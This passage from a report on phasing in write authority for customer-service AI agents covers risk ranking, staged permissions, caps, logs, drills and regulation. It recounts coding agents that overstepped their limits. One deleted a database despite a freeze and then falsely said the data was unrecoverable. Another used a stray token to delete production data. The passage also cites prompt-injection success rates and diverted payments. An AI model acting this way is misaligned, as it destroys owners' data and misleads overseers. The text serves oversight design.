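| When will someone notice? | Within days, or when the patient arrives | Possibly not until the insured person dies | Usually within hours or days |
| Money at stake | Little | The whole sum insured | Up to the payment limit |
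| Worst harm | Delayed treatment | A family loses its income | Missed rent, or money lost to a criminal |

Whether a write can be reversed is, on its own, a poor guide to its risk. An insurer can correct a wrongly changed beneficiary in a minute, but the policyholder has no reason to check the name and may die before anyone does. A write is reversible in practice only if somebody notices the mistake while the firm can still undo it. By that measure, a beneficiary change is about as hard to reverse as an outgoing payment, and a moved appointment is much easier to reverse than either.

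Firms can improve a write's ranking. An insurer could send notice of a beneficiary change to the policyholder's existing address and any other contact on file, so that mistakes are noticed sooner. A bank could hold the first payment to a new payee for a day to give itself more time to cancel.

The ranking also has to account for the individual customer. Postponing a routine dental cleaning does little harm, but postponing a heart check-up for a patient who has become breathless could be the most dangerous write the agent makes. A clinic should therefore rank appointment types separately and keep the agent away from the urgent ones.

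### Five stages of authority

A firm can give an agent more authority gradually, as evidence supports it. Software teams have long run new systems in parallel with old ones and released changes to a few users first. The stages and conditions proposed below apply these practices to service agents. Each firm would have to set its own numbers.

| Stage | What the agent may do | Evidence needed to enter | When to fall back |
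|---|---|---|---|
| Read only | Look up the customer's records and answer questions | Engineers fail to write with any credential the agent can reach | The agent reads another customer's record, so the firm takes it offline |
| Shadow mode | Propose writes on real cases, which software records but doesn't carry out | Every kind of task runs to the end in a test system | A proposed write changes a live record |
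| Draft for staff | Prepare a write that an employee checks and submits | Reviewers find few wrong proposals and can explain the causes | Staff miss too many planted errors |
| Mediated submission | Prepare a draft that software submits after the customer confirms | The violation bound meets the target, and staff pass a reversal drill | A serious wrong write, or a change with no matching approval |
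| Limited unattended writes | Make low-risk changes under a standing permission, within caps | Several months of mediated submission without a serious error | Any breach of a cap, or a significant change to the model, tools or policy |

The firm should grant authority for each tool separately. A clinic's agent might record text-message preferences unattended and move routine visits once the patient confirms, while its proposals to cancel surgery stay in shadow mode. Some writes, such as a change of beneficiary, may never go beyond a draft for staff.

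Drafts for staff and mediated submission both belong at the fourth level of the Mills Review's scale because a human approves each write, an employee in the first case and the customer in the second. The scale describes the human's role, so a firm still has to decide what evidence justifies each move.

Shadow mode provides the most realistic evidence available before the agent can do harm, but a shadow agent doesn't talk to the customer. For example, it may follow a clerk's call and propose the dispute it would have filed. This tests whether it picks the right transaction and amount, but not whether it gives a clear notice or gets a valid confirmation. When the agent and clerk disagree, the clerk may be wrong, so a reviewer should judge both versions without knowing who produced which.

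Write volume limits what each stage can establish. A bank with 100,000 writes a month reaches 30,000 in about nine days, though checking them all at two minutes each would take 1,000 staff hours. A clinic with 500 appointment changes a month would need five years to reach the same number. After three months without an error, it could show at best an error rate below 1 in 500. The clinic could use its vendor's results from other clinics, but those clinics have different booking rules. It may do better to accept the weaker bound, keep requiring the patient's confirmation and limit the agent to changes that staff can easily reverse.

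Fall-back conditions should be strict in the first weeks. If the true violation rate were 1 in 10,000, the chance of two or more violations in the first 5,000 writes would be 9%. A second violation that early is therefore a good reason to return the agent to preparing drafts for staff while someone investigates. The bank should do the same after a single serious error, such as a payment to the wrong person.

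### When agents destroyed production data

The best-known cases of agents damaging production data involve coding agents, which often have much wider access than a service agent needs.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, reported that Replit's coding agent had deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives. Lemkin had told the agent to make no changes, but no technical control enforced the instruction. The agent then wrongly claimed that the data could not be restored. Replit responded by separating customers' development databases from their production ones.

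In early 2026 Alexey Grigorev, who runs the course platform DataTalks.Club, described how Anthropic's Claude Code had run a command that deleted the platform's cloud infrastructure, including the production database and its automatic backups. Amazon's support staff recovered the data about a day later.

In April 2026 Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies, reported a similar loss. A coding agent in the editor Cursor was working on a test environment when it ran into a problem with its credentials. It then used an access token it had found in an unrelated file to delete PocketOS's production database. The backups were deleted too because the hosting company stored them in the same place, but the hosting company later recovered the data.

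| Case | Missing safeguard | Assumption that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Replit | Separate test and production databases, and a freeze that software enforced | No write bypasses the gate |
| DataTalks.Club | Human review of destructive commands, and backups out of the agent's reach | Errors can be reversed |
| PocketOS | A token limited to one job, and separate backups | Both |

Restricting the agent to a few narrow, gated tools would have prevented all three deletions, provided it had no other way to reach the database. A service agent with only a dispute tool can't delete a database, but it can file a hundred wrong disputes without anyone noticing. Such errors rarely become news, so a lack of public reports from banks and clinics is poor evidence that their agents make no mistakes.

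### Limits, logs and drills

A firm should cap the number of writes as well as their value, so that an agent can't make mistakes faster than staff can repair them. Suppose a clinic takes four hours to detect a fault, and its staff can repair 40 appointments in a day. A cap of ten changes an hour would limit the damage to at most 40 appointments, which staff could repair in a day. The cap has to apply across all conversations, not to each call separately.

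Random checks are too slow to be the only form of monitoring. If 1 write in 1,000 is wrong and staff check 100 a day, they have less than a 10% chance of finding an error on any given day and need about a month to reach a 95% chance. At 100,000 writes a month, there would be about 100 wrong records by then. A program can recheck every write overnight against a separately written set of rules, as Yu, Kim and Choi did when they evaluated their own gate. Staff can then check what the rules don't cover.

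The log should record the proposed call, the facts the gate used, the rule versions, the customer's approval and the outcome. To test whether an investigator could rely on the log two years later, the firm can pick 20 writes at random and ask someone outside the team to reconstruct each one from the log alone, including which draft the customer approved.

A bank also has to decide who can stop the agent. Cao (2026) argues in *Before giving AI agents power, bankers should ask questions* that banks should establish the limits of delegation, the consequences of errors and who can intervene. A night-shift supervisor should be able to disable a single write tool without waiting for the vendor, while customers can still ask questions and report errors. In a drill, the bank should measure the time between the order to stop and the last write, including writes from requests already queued. It should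 also check that callers reach a person, because a complaint made while the agent is off still counts as notice.

Reversal drills resemble the backup tests that IT departments have run for decades. Engineers put wrong addresses on 50 accounts in a copy of the production system, and staff who haven't been told which accounts were changed must find and correct them. The bank records how many they find and how long it takes. A customer may have moved again since the agent's mistake, so the repair tool should check that the record still contains the agent's value before restoring the old one. If it doesn't, the tool should send the case to a person.

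### Retesting after a change

Evidence about an agent applies to the version the firm tested, because replacing the language model can alter behavior that nobody meant to change. In tests by Sankar and colleagues, adding LeanGuard with explanations raised the task success of a Qwen model with 2 billion parameters from 68.3% to 72.7%, but lowered that of the 27-billion-parameter model from 77.7% to 71.2%. Part of the difference may be chance, but a bank still can't assume that a gate that suits one model will suit its replacement.

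More capable models can also be easier to attack. In the same team's tests on DTap, attacks in the agent's instructions succeeded 46.7% of the time against the smallest model and 74.4% of the time against one with 9 billion parameters when neither had the read-only gate. With the gate, the rates fell to 3.3% and 11.0%. The largest model, which came from a later release, had a rate of 40.3% without the gate. A firm therefore can't reliably judge a new model's vulnerability from its size or age without testing it.

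After a change of model, a gate can still block one kind of attack while another risk increases. Yu, Kim and Choi repeated their AgentDojo banking test with Llama 3.3 70B, and the gate again stopped every payment to the attacker. But the agent diverted a payment to someone already in the customer's history in 11 of 140 attacked runs (7.9%), up from 8 of 288 (2.8%) with Gemma. A bank that retested only payments to the attacker would have missed this increase.

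The firm doesn't have to repeat every test after each change. A deterministic gate makes the same decision on a given call whichever model proposes it, so tests of the rules remain valid when the model changes. The following division between tests to repeat and tests to keep is a proposal.

| What changed | Evidence that expires | Where the agent restarts |
|---|---|---|
| Model or prompt | The share of forbidden proposals, the quality of replies and resistance to attacks | Shadow mode for all writes |
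| Tool or account system | Bypass tests, checks of the gate's facts and the rules for that tool | Shadow mode for the affected writes |
| Policy or law | Tests of every rule that differs after recompiling | Drafts for staff for the affected writes |
| Login or confirmation screen | Evidence that the right customer approved the right draft | Drafts for staff for all writes that need approval |

Respondents to the FCA complained that suppliers continuously update large models without users being able to see the changes. A bank should therefore have a contract that fixes the model version and requires notice of any change. It can also run the same few hundred test conversations every night and investigate if the results shift.

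### What the FCA, Singapore and published standards ask for

The FCA supports firms in testing AI on real customers. Its *AI Live Testing Revised Terms of Reference*, which covers applications from January 2026, describes three phases. First, the firm and the regulator discuss the system and its main risks. Then they examine how the firm plans to test, safeguard and monitor it. Finally, the firm monitors the system in live use against the risks and measures already identified, and both sides assess the findings.

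To join the FCA's scheme, a firm needs a working prototype that it has already partly tested and plans to deploy within months. It has to show how it would test the system live against clearly defined risks. If the use changes materially, the firm has to discuss it with the FCA again. The scheme doesn't audit or certify anything, and its terms set no maximum error rate. A bank that takes part gets expert criticism of its evidence, but it can't present participation as approval.

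The FCA tests the system as the firm will use it. Its *AI Live Testing now open for applications* (2026) defines a system to include the model, its context, governance, human involvement, evaluation methods and the controls on inputs and outputs. This definition suits a service agent because the agent's safety depends heavily on the gate and the people around it.

NatWest, Monzo and Santander were in the first live-testing group, according to the FCA. FX News Group's *Barclays, Experian, Lloyds, and UBS chosen by FCA to live test* (2026) reports that the second group's projects include agentic payments. The FCA had planned to publish an evaluation by the end of 2026, but its *FS25/5* now gives the first quarter of 2027. Until then, firms have little public evidence from live testing.

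That report may help with a question respondents raised in 2025 about whether 90% accuracy was enough or 95% was necessary, and whether an AI system had to match a human or do significantly better. The answer should depend on what the agent is writing to the records. A bank could measure its clerks' error rate on disputes and require the agent to do better, since an agent is more likely to repeat a mistake.

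The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued guidelines on AI risk in October 2026. Tan (2026), in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*, reports that they apply to all financial institutions and that MAS expects boards and senior managers to oversee AI risks with clear accountability. Firms are also accountable for AI that third parties develop or operate, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). Firms can adapt the measures to their own risks.

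According to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, the MAS guidelines cover AI agents. Their requirements on oversight and risk management take effect in October 2027. The requirements most relevant here, on controls across a system's life cycle, follow in October 2028. Simmons & Simmons' *MAS Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2026) lists testing, human oversight and cybersecurity among these controls in the 2025 draft. MAS plans to consult firms in 2027 on whether agents need further guidance.

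A white paper that MAS published with banks and technology firms in July 2026 comes much closer to describing a gate. Its framework, Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), places checkpoints before an agent's actions. Xinhua's *Singapore unveils safeguards framework for AI agents in finance* (2026) reports that these verify and record each proposed action to keep it within set mandates and risk limits. Companies have tried SAFR in payments, wealth management and client services. SAFR is an industry proposal, not a binding rule, but it suggests that checking an agent's actions in advance is becoming accepted practice in finance.

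General standards cover the rest of the method. ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2 sets out the structure of an assurance case, including its claims, arguments and evidence. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework recommends that organizations involve assessors who didn't build the system, and that they decide who can switch it off when it behaves in unintended ways. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for managing AI across an organization, and firms can be certified against it. None of these standards specifies how many clean trials an agent needs before it may file a dispute, so a bank has to choose that number and defend it to its supervisor.
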